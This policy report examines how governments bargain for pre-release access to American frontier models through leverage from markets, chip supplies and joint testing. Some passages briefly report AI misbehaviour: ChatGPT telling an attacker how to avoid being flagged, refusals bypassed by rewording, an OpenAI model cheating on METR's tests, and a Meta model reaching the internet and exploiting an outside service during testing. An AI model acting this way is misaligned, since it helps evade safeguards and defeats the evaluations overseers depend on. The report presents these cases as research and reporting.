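Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and found its safety procedures inadequate. The Logic reported that, in a letter that same week, the company promised to strengthen them and said that under its new rules it would have alerted the police to the first account. The government warned that it could force changes through legislation, according to Reuters' *Canadian minister to meet with OpenAI's Altman to discuss safety measures* (2026).

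On 4 March, 22 days after the shooting, Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed to provide a report on the systems the company was developing to identify dangerous users and people who repeatedly broke its rules. Altman also agreed to set up a direct contact with Canada's national police and to direct people in distress to local support services, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

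The Canadian AI Safety Institute's role was less clear. Solomon first said he would ask it to examine OpenAI's "model" and advise his office (paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026)). On 10 April he said it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). On 30 April he corrected himself, saying the institute was still settling "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms (Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026)).

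By then the institute was negotiating over documents about safeguards rather than a model to test. Documents were the right thing to ask for in this case, because Solomon wanted to know how OpenAI decides when to call the police, which he described as a "black box". OpenAI's system had flagged the account but its staff chose not to report it, and testing an unreleased model would not have explained their choice.

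OpenAI had a fair reason to negotiate over the details, because if its exact thresholds leaked, dangerous users could learn to stay just below them. But the institute had no legal power to break a deadlock, and Solomon said the government needed to see the information before it could decide how to regulate. OpenAI could therefore delay new rules by delaying the documents, although there is no evidence that it did so on purpose.

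In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public report on the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. It said ChatGPT had explained why it had flagged content from the attacker's first account and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. The attacker got past some later refusals by repeating or slightly rewording requests. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

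The institute could have looked for that weakness with an ordinary ChatGPT account, but it would need OpenAI's internal records to learn whether the company's systems ever flagged the second account. Mark Follman, the journalist who wrote the report, asked OpenAI about this and got no answer, according to Vennavally-Rao. The institute may know more, but there is no sign that it has published the report Solomon promised in April.

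### What worked best

| | Japan | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Yes, without fines | Yes, with fines of up to 30 million won | No |
| Announced agreements with leading US developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None known for the institute, but OpenAI made promises to the AI minister |
| Public promise of pre-release access for the safety body | No | No | No |
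| Most concrete gain in 2026 | Google's offer of a cybersecurity model to defenders | Four places in Project Glasswing, which became unusable within about ten days | OpenAI's promises on police contact, and talks over its internal procedures |

The existing laws seem to have produced the least. Japan's law has no penalty, and developers can see that South Korea's maximum fine is trivial. Canada's threat to legislate may have worked better because OpenAI couldn't know how strict the law would be. But such a threat weakens if the government doesn't act on it, and at the end of April Canada had still not decided whether its planned online harms bill would cover chatbots.

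AI companies have tended to sign memoranda when they open local offices. According to Anthropic's announcement of its Tokyo office, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the agreement with Japan's institute on the same trip on which he met the prime minister and customers. The Korean memorandum also came in the week of an office opening. A company entering a market wants good relations with the government, and an agreement to exchange views is an easy way to build them. But opening an office does not guarantee an agreement. OpenAI opened in Tokyo in 2024 and did not sign with the institute until two years later.

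South Korea's commercial and industrial importance probably helped it more. Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips that AI companies need, and their products are used worldwide, so flaws in them matter well beyond South Korea. Anthropic also has large Korean customers, including the web company Naver. Anthropic has not explained how it chose Glasswing members, so the connection is plausible but unproven. These ties did not protect the Korean members in June.

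The public scandal got the fastest response and the clearest change in a company's behaviour, but the press was criticising OpenAI as well as Ottawa was, so the change can't be credited to Canada alone. A safety body can't plan around scandals, because they come only after people have been hurt and give a government leverage mainly over the subject of the scandal. OpenAI's embarrassment over a police referral, for example, gave Canada no obvious claim to test the company's next model for hacking abilities.

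None of the three countries is known to have secured pre-release testing. Britain secured it through promises that developers made to its prime minister, backed by a laboratory that they found useful. Japan is now trying to build a similar laboratory. If its institute grows as planned and developers still offer only exchanges of views, the companies' own reluctance or pressure from Washington will be a more likely explanation than a shortage of skilled testers.

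## How market size and supply chains create bargaining power

A government whose testers can't persuade a developer to share a model may still control something the developer needs. American AI companies sell to customers around the world, and their models run on chips that no country makes alone. Whether this control can secure access depends on how much the developer would lose by refusing, and on how much of the harm the government's own people would suffer.

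### When a market gives leverage

A government can use its market as leverage if the developer earns a lot there, the government can stop the sales, and the developer believes it would.

A government's leverage depends more on a company's profit in the country than on its sales there, because the company loses little by leaving a market where it only breaks even. Expected growth also adds leverage, even where current sales are small.

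A government needs legal power to stop sales. The European Commission has that power under the AI Act, but South Korea's penalties are trivial, and Britain, Japan and Canada would have to pass a new law or interpret an existing one broadly.

Customers can also get around a ban. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), so a ban would have to cover those partners' cloud services too. Even then, a German carmaker might buy access through its American subsidiary.

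Italy showed in 2023 that a European country could close its market to an AI product. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italy was a small part of OpenAI's business, but other European regulators were also examining ChatGPT, so the company had reason to fear the ban would spread.

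The ban also hurt Italians. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, compared the coding output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around internet blocks. A ban today would probably do more harm, because companies have since built AI models into much more of their work.

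How much a ban hurts local users depends on what else they can buy. Many of Anthropic's largest clients have no long-term contract and could leave, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). If Anthropic refused a test that OpenAI and Google accepted, European customers could switch, so the European Commission could ban Anthropic's model without hurting them too much. If all three refused, for example because the White House had asked them to, a ban would leave Europe without the best models. Market leverage is therefore strongest against a developer that refuses alone and weakest when Washington has asked for the refusal.

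Developers can also threaten to leave, but their threats are also hard to believe. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

### The Brussels effect

A rule in one large market can change how a company behaves everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article, which she expanded into a book in 2020. A company that has redesigned its product for the EU may sell the same version worldwide because one version is cheaper to make than two. Many companies extended parts of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to customers elsewhere for this reason.

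Bradford gives five conditions. The market has to be large enough that companies stay despite the rule, and the regulator needs the expertise and the penalties to enforce it. The rule also has to be stricter than rules elsewhere, or companies would already be complying. The rule has to protect or target something that can't easily move to another jurisdiction, such as European consumers. Making a separate version for other countries has to be impractical or expensive, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

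Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. In their analysis, a company decides whether to stay in the EU and whether to sell its EU version elsewhere. Compliance could reduce demand by making the product more expensive or less useful. A large fall in demand inside the EU makes leaving more attractive, while a large fall outside it makes a separate EU version more attractive. Separate versions cost most when a developer has to split the product early in its development and then maintain both.

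Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected some of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, an estimated 5–15% of its AI market, to spread abroad. They thought this was more likely for medical devices than for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Rules for general-purpose models might also spread if developers had to change a model fundamentally to comply. But they were writing about the Commission's proposal, before lawmakers added the duties for models with systemic risk, so their forecast doesn't establish what would happen with a power to test models.

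Access to a model seems unlikely to spread in this way. If the EU required a model to refuse certain requests, the developer might well run the same filter everywhere. But it can open an account for testers in Brussels without opening one for testers in Tokyo, at almost no extra cost, so Bradford's last condition fails. Britain, for example, had early access for years without Japan's institute getting early access as a result.

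Some testing benefits users in every country, such as when a tester finds a jailbreak and the developer fixes it. Developers can also reuse documents, for example by sending South Korea much of a safety report they wrote for the European Union.

Other governments might copy the EU law itself. Siegmann and Anderljung call this a *de jure* effect and describe four ways it could happen: a country imitates a law it admires, the EU promotes the law in international talks, companies that already comply lobby for it elsewhere, or the EU makes trade depend on adopting it. They thought imitation was most likely in countries that need to be compatible with EU rules and have no large AI companies to object.

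A company that already meets a product standard loses little when a second country adopts it, but every country that copied a testing requirement would add another test. If five governments each took two weeks, one after another, a launch would be delayed by ten weeks. If they all tested at once, the delay would be two weeks, but the developer would have to supervise five groups of outsiders. Developers would therefore have good reason to lobby against other countries adopting the requirement.

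### Products that reached Europe late

A company can also offer the same product in different regions at different times. American developers have done this repeatedly in Europe.

Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had complained in June that Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy risks. This is the closest precedent for a testing duty, because the regulator wanted information before launch and Google waited until it had dealt with the objections.

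Meta delayed the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts. It released the assistant there in March 2025 with fewer features. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for delaying its Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Anthropic brought its Claude chatbot to the EU ten months after launching it in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU less than three months after its first release.

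In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold the image-interpreting versions of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Meta gave these models away, so it lost less direct revenue by withholding them than a company that charges for each use would have.

None of these cases involved a government asking to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. They do show that companies can easily make Europe wait, which weakens the EU's influence over launches elsewhere. But most companies eventually come back, so they evidently consider the market worth some trouble.

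A delay limited to Europe also doesn't protect Europeans from models that can be used for hacking. If a model goes on sale in the United States while the AI Office is still testing it, a criminal there can use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. European officials may still learn from the test what to prepare for.

### Revenue and use by region

The best public figures on an American AI developer's foreign revenue come from Anthropic's planned share sale. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. Its total revenue that year was $4.6 billion, so foreign customers paid roughly $1.5 billion.

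Anthropic has grown much larger since then. Its amended filing shows revenue of just under $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. At that pace, the company would take in about $68 billion a year. If foreign customers still account for a third of revenue, they would pay about $23 billion of that, but their share may have changed.

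Foreign customers make up a much larger share of Anthropic's users than of its revenue. In September 2025 the company said that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). But subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of its revenue that year, and most of the rest came from businesses that paid by usage. A count of users therefore overstates what Anthropic would lose if a country closed its market.

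Use also varies between rich countries. South Koreans used Claude more per person than Americans did in 2025. Anthropic's September 2025 index, which adjusts for working-age population, placed Canada and Britain somewhat below the United States and Japan lower still. Anthropic's Korean business customers include the game company Nexon. Nam reported from the Seoul office opening that Naver had given Claude's coding tool to its entire engineering unit, the largest such deployment in Asia. LG's technology services arm planned to extend Claude to the whole group. These customers make South Korea worth more to Anthropic, but they would also be the first to complain if the South Korean government blocked Claude.

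Other developers have more at stake in Europe. OpenAI told EU regulators that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2025, more than a quarter of the EU's population. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of that came from advertising, which a ban on one Gemini model would not directly affect, but Google is building Gemini into its search engine and other products.

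### What a lost market would cost

A rough calculation shows how these differences affect a developer's decision. Suppose each government could close its market to Anthropic for a year if the company refused to let it test a new model for two weeks before launch. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic's worldwide sales are $68 billion a year, and a third come from abroad.
- Foreign sales follow the size of each economy in 2024. The total for the world outside the United States and China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, was about $63 trillion.
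- Anthropic keeps 15% of each sale as profit. This was its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter.
- Granting access costs $15 million. Staff and secure equipment account for $5 million, and a 0.1% chance of a leak that would cost $10 billion accounts for the rest.
- The new model raises sales by 10%, so a delay of two weeks costs two weeks of that increase.

The access costs and the 10% increase are invented. The last two columns show the minimum probability Anthropic would have to assign to a ban for granting access to be cheaper than refusing it.

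| Market | Economy, 2024 | Estimated yearly sales | Estimated yearly profit | Chance of a ban needed if only that market waits | Chance needed if the whole world waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $19.4 trillion | $7.0 billion | $1.05 billion | 2% | 5% |
| Japan | $4.0 trillion | $1.4 billion | $210 million | 8% | 26% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $1.3 billion | $195 million | 8% | 28% |
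| Canada | $2.2 trillion | $0.8 billion | $120 million | 13% | 45% |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $0.7 billion | $105 million | 15% | 52% |

A two-week launch delay in the EU costs Anthropic about $4 million. With the $15 million for access, the total is $19 million, or about 2% of the $1.05 billion in yearly profit. If Anthropic held back the launch everywhere, the delay would cost about $39 million and the total would rise to $54 million, or 5%.

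The EU therefore needs only a slightly believable threat of a ban. If the whole world had to wait, South Korea would have to convince Anthropic that a ban was about as likely as not. Britain and Japan fall between them. But the real chance of a ban in Britain, Japan or Canada is close to zero until that country passes a law that allows one.

The split between countries is the weakest part of the estimate. South Korea's heavy use of Claude suggests that sales there are higher than the table shows. The table probably understates sales in most other rich countries too, because poorer countries are likely to spend a smaller share of their income on AI.

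The profit figure could be too high or too low. The 15% margin excludes staff shares and some donations, and with those included, Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter on revenue of $11.6 billion, or about 8%.

But losing a region could cost much more than its average profit, because Anthropic would still owe money for computing it no longer needed. In a draft of the filing from June, 80% of its $518 billion in planned computing costs came from contracts it couldn't cancel or had to pay for even if it didn't use the capacity, according to Deutscher (2026), *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*. If losing the EU reduced Anthropic's costs by only a fifth of the lost revenue, a ban would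 cost it $5.6 billion a year.

Anthropic could probably use much of that capacity elsewhere. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, and the company could have rented less with fewer customers to serve.

The margin makes little difference to the percentages, because a higher margin raises the cost of both a delay and a ban. In the $5.6 billion case, the EU would still need only a 4% chance of a ban if the whole world waited.

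American pressure makes a much bigger difference. A 50% chance of a $2 billion penalty from Washington has an expected cost of $1 billion, nearly as much as the annual EU profit shown in the table. Then, even if a European ban were certain, it would barely persuade Anthropic to share, and no smaller market could persuade it alone.

### Supplies that American developers need

Closing a market costs a developer revenue. Cutting off supplies could stop it from building or running its models, and could also worry the US government, which wants American companies to lead in AI.

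Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it lists shortages of computing and the materials needed for it among its main risks (春夏冬, 2026, *米アンソロピックが上場申請、ナスダックに「ANT」 1〜6月の売上高162億ドル、純損失807億ドル*). By November it had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. But it gets its computing from American companies, which depend on foreign factories, so a foreign government that cut off a component would hit Amazon, Google or Nvidia before it hit Anthropic.

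| Supply | Who controls it | Whom a cut-off would hurt first | Public link to model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean memory chips | Samsung and SK hynix, under South Korean export law | Both companies and the South Korean economy | A proposal by an academic |
| Dutch lithography machines | ASML, under Dutch export licences | ASML and the leading chipmakers | None found |
| Japanese materials and equipment | Mostly private companies, under Japanese export law | Japanese suppliers and Asian chipmakers | A general aim in the government's AI plan |
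| Data-centre sites | Governments and electricity networks | Local builders and customers | None found |
| Foreign investment | Funds, including several owned by states | The funds, which would miss the returns | None found |

Of these supplies, American developers probably depend most directly on **Korean memory chips**. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and Micron could not quickly replace the other two.

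After the American directive of June 2026 cut off South Korean users, Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, said that no advanced AI can operate without semiconductors and argued that South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to "secure its position as a trusted partner" (Nam 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). That sounds more like offering to supply chips reliably in return for access than threatening to withhold them. No public evidence shows that the government adopted his idea.

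A South Korean ban on memory chip exports would first hurt South Korea, whose largest export is semiconductors. It would also hurt AI developers whether or not they had shared their models, since the same memory goes into chips for all of them. Existing data centres would keep running, so the shortage would mostly slow new ones. The United States could respond by withholding American chipmaking equipment, which Samsung and SK hynix need.

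An offer would do South Korea less harm. In October 2025 Samsung and SK signed preliminary agreements to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Seoul could have asked for early testing in return for public help with such projects, though there is no sign that it did. But Samsung and SK hynix want to sell anyway, so OpenAI has little reason to give the government anything in return for supplies it can already buy.

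Dutch lithography machines look like an even stronger point of control. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government decides on export licences and has never let ASML sell them to China, a policy the US government pressed it to adopt.

A Dutch ban on exporting ASML's machines to American chipmakers or their Taiwanese supplier, TSMC, would work slowly. Factories already own many of the machines, so an AI developer might not notice the effect for a year or more, by which time it would have replaced the model in dispute. Stopping spare parts and repairs would work faster. But ASML makes important parts of the machines' light source in San Diego, so Washington could stop production too. The Netherlands would also damage its most valuable company over a test that the AI Office, rather than the Dutch government,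 would carry out.

Japanese suppliers dominate several lesser-known steps in chipmaking. They make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the equipment that applies it. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main photoresist producers, which gives the Japanese government more influence over JSR than it has over an ordinary private company. Chip factories can't store photoresist for long, so a cut-off would affect them sooner than a ban on new machines would.

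In its July 2026 AI plan, Japan seeks "negotiating power" from such supplies, which is the closest any of these governments has come to an official policy of using them as leverage. But the plan contains no threat to cut them off and no request for a particular model in exchange.

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials. Japan gave security reasons, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation. South Korean chipmakers found other sources and kept their factories running, while some Japanese suppliers lost sales. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode suggests that a country can threaten to restrict supplies only a few times before its customers find alternatives.

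China had more success with a supply threat against the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago. By early July, China had agreed to approve more exports, and the United States had in return lifted some of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software.

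A supply threat can change American export policy when shortages appear quickly, substitutes are scarce and the threatening country is willing to accept the harm to itself. Rare earths met those conditions better than lithography machines do. China was also already a rival of the United States, whereas South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence and the Netherlands relies on NATO. These three countries would be risking their security as well as their trade.

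**Data-centre sites** give a host government a different kind of influence, because it can speed up planning permission, find electricity and provide land. Before construction, the developer can usually go elsewhere, so the government has to compete with other hosts. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that once a foreign company has built something it can't move, the host can demand better terms. He was thinking mainly of mines and oilfields, but a data centre is also hard to move.

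Hosting a data centre gives a government less leverage over an AI developer than it may seem. The developer often rents capacity from a cloud company that owns the building, and it can move its model to another data centre over the internet. Blocking a data centre could also leave local customers with slower service. Hosting one doesn't let the government examine the model either, because the operator can keep the weights encrypted.

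The United Arab Emirates came closest to trading data-centre sites and investment for advanced AI. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a leading user, and also promised to invest in American data centres. In return it expected permission to buy large numbers of Nvidia's best chips. It negotiated with the US government, which controlled chip exports, and gained computing power but no right to test OpenAI's models.

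Foreign investment has helped pay for American AI. Sacra lists Singapore's GIC as a lead investor in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, alongside MGX of the United Arab Emirates and Singapore's Temasek. Qatar's state fund joined an earlier round. SoftBank, Japan's largest investor in OpenAI, is a private company that the Japanese government doesn't control.

Shareholders can't easily take back money they have already invested, and those in Anthropic have limited control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust chooses most of the directors. A state fund has more influence when the company needs new money. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it had no urgent need to raise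 more. But its computing commitments are several times larger, and it could come to depend more on outside money if its growth slows.

An investor that asked for a model as well as a financial return might also face legal obstacles in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, can examine even a small stake if it gives a foreigner access to sensitive technical information. A request for an unreleased model or its weights could lead to such a review. South Korea has also already promised $350 billion of investment in its tariff deal and can't offer the same money again for access to models.

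## Pooled testing, national models and other ways to need less access

A government that can't make a developer share its model can try to depend on that developer less. It can share the testing with other governments, wait until the model is on sale, rely on private evaluators, or use models that the US government can't switch off. How well this works depends on what the government wants the model for. A slightly weaker model is enough for a bank looking for flaws in its own software, but a safety body that wants to know what Mythos 5.2 would do for a criminal has to test that model itself.

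### What the international network does

Governments already test models together through a network founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

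The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The network now concentrates on the science of measuring AI. In July 2026 it finished its first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of language models. The guide includes advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This advice helps testers who already have access to a model.

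Members have published three joint tests.

| Date | Models | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models, some of them open | Agents' handling of fraud, private data and hacking tasks | Models were unreliable judges of whether an agent had behaved safely |

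*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, for which members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages, and speakers of each language checked the answers. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five kinds of safeguard.

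The third test gave agents simulated tools and asked them to commit fraud, or gave them harmless tasks with malicious instructions hidden in a file. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that these judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, usually because the judges were too lenient. In the hacking part, members ran two open-source models on 119 tasks. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, but the choice of benchmark mattered a great deal.

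These results help anyone designing a test, and an institute working alone would have struggled to cover so many languages. But they don't replace early access. Anyone could download the three models that members named, and there is no public evidence that the network has ever tested an unreleased model.

Joint testing can also leave a government dependent on another government instead of on a developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's role in the three tests and finds that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. Canada translated, checked answers and analysed results, but has no documented role in running a model in any of the tests. It may have chosen that role, and the published reports may leave some work out. Still, if Singapore or Britain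 stopped running the tests, Canada would have the results but little practice at repeating the tests itself.

### Whether members could share results or demand access together

If AISI passed on what it learned from unreleased models, the other members of the network would need less access of their own. Britain has done this with one partner, the United States, under their 2024 agreement. There is no public sign that it shares unpublished results with the whole network.

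Developers would probably object if weaknesses they had disclosed to AISI in confidence were shared through pooled testing, because the information could reach a regulator. The EU's participant in the July 2025 test was the AI Office, which can now fine developers.

Before the network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to work out what information to share. That was still an open question in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Some of the most valuable results of a pre-release test are dangerous details such as jailbreak methods and data on chemical weapons, and Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should withhold such details but otherwise be as transparent as possible.

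Members could also ask for access together, and ban sales of a model if its developer refused. By the rough calculation based on Anthropic's sales, if a two-week test delayed the launch everywhere, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea, each acting alone, would have to make a ban at least 26% likely before Anthropic would rather share. Together they account for about $630 million of its estimated yearly profit, so a joint ban would need to be only 9% likely, provided they settled for one shared test. With the EU included, the figure falls to about 3%.

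American pressure would still outweigh most of this. If sharing carried a 50% chance of a $2 billion penalty from Washington, the four countries could not persuade Anthropic to share even if they were certain to ban it otherwise. If the EU joined them, the ban would have to be about 63% likely to persuade Anthropic.

The bigger difficulty is keeping the group together. Suppose access is worth 5 points to a country, carrying out a ban would do 3 points of harm to its businesses, and the joint threat has a 70% chance of working. Staying in the group is worth 2.6 points on average (70% of 5, minus 30% of 3). If the developer privately offers that country the same access, leaving is worth the full 5. The developer gains too, because it faces a weaker threat from the countries that remain. Each member can see that the others might leave, which gives it a reason to leave first.

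Members could prevent this by agreeing that no member will accept access the others can't have. But Britain would have the most to lose from this rule, because it already gets better access than the rest. In practice, governments have negotiated separately. Britain lobbied the White House for AISI, the EU negotiated with Anthropic for ENISA, and Japan and South Korea signed their own memoranda.

US membership makes the network an especially unlikely place to organise a joint demand. CAISI founded it, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) to use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". American officials would hear of any plan early and could oppose it from inside. US membership also benefits the other members. CAISI contributes technical work, including code that members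 used in the third joint test, and companies may trust the network more because their own government belongs to it.

The other nine could work without the United States, which is not listed as a participant in the second or third joint test. A separate group that bargained over American models would be more provocative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. According to the draft, signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a bargaining group of allies. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

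### Waiting until a model is on sale

A safety body that waits for the launch can query an ordinary commercial model without special permission and for as long as it likes. The extra time helps because a rushed test can underestimate a model. AISI found in 2026 that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing. After release, researchers can also study how people use AI. AISI's analysis of 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents provided evidence of this that no laboratory test could have replaced.

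But criminals get the model on the same day as the testers. AISI found a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, and criminals could exploit a flaw like that before the developer had time to fix it.

Waiting for a model to go on sale works worst for the models that governments worry about most. In September 2026 a foreign safety body could buy access to Fable 5.1 and test its filters, but it couldn't buy access to the less guarded Mythos 5.1. Waiting doesn't help at all with a model that a developer uses only in-house, because that model never goes on sale.

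### Relying on private evaluators

A government can also read the findings of outside evaluators such as METR, which is American, or Apollo Research, which is British. They have experienced staff, and a developer may find them less threatening than a regulator. An order like the June directive would also still let an American evaluator's American staff use the model when a foreign government's staff could not.

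But private evaluators also have trouble getting access. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the British government's plan for the industry, lists access to information among the main challenges. Adan and colleagues looked at AI and cloud companies' free-credit programmes for researchers and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. An evaluator that depends on such credits may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company providing them. RUSI expects evaluators to need deeper access as models improve, and reports that some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have been given.

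Private testers also face the same technical problems as governments. In June 2026 METR reported that an OpenAI model had cheated so much on its tests that METR couldn't reliably measure the model's abilities, according to Uppsala University (2026). In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service after a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular, eWeek reported.

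A government that uses private evaluators therefore needs fewer staff and less money, but the developer still decides who gets access and usually agrees the scope of the test with the evaluator. British officials may want to know whether a model could attack the software that British water companies use, but an American evaluator working for the developer has no particular reason to find out.

### National models

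Since the US directive of June 2026, several governments and companies have put more effort into their own models. Their projects differ widely in ambition.

| Project | Ability shown so far | Money or computing | Reliance on American technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industry model | None known | No figure known | Not known |
| South Korea's foundation models | Notable, but below the best American and Chinese models | About $390 million in public support pledged in 2025 | Nvidia processors |
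| South Korea's cybersecurity model | None known | Reuses the foundation models | Probably the same |
| Sakana AI's Fugu (Japan) | Matches Fable 5 on some benchmarks | Did not require training a frontier model | Depends on which models it coordinates |
| Noetra (Japan) | None known | About 27,500 processors planned | Nvidia processors |

The British project is the hardest to assess. RUSI reported that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June that they would help design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. These are defence and engineering companies, and none is known for training large language models. They could bring specialised data and demanding customers, which would suit a model for military or industrial use better than one meant to rival GPT-6.2 Astra.

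Four South Korean models from the first half of 2026 entered the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to figures from South Korea's science ministry that Brookings cites. For all of 2025, the ministry counted 59 notable American models, 35 Chinese ones and eight South Korean ones. A model can make the list for its influence or training cost as well as its performance, so these counts don't measure how far behind South Korea is.

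The ministry also promised a cybersecurity model by the end of 2026. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that it plans to train its existing national models further on security data. This is much cheaper than building a frontier model, and a Korean bank could keep using the resulting model after an American export order. But extra training can improve a weaker model only to a limited extent, and the strongest hacking results of 2026 came from general frontier models. When Ha Jung-woo took over South Korea's AI policy in August, critics were already asking whether officials were evaluating the national models properly and what anyone would use them for, Nam reported. Ha said the whole project needed a review.

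Fugu, a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, sends work to several existing models and combines their outputs. In June it matched Fable 5 on benchmarks, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). If any one model becomes unavailable, Sakana can protect customers by replacing it with another. But if the best models Fugu uses are American, a broad export order would remove them all at once and make Fugu worse immediately.

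Money and chips limit all of these efforts. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The EU's programme for large AI computing centres aims for about €30 billion in public and private money over several years, roughly a twentieth of that. Even well-funded projects mostly buy American processors. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories, has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations but will run on Nvidia chips. Washington can't easily switch off a model that a country has trained and stored on its own machines, but it could stop the country from buying the chips to train the next one.

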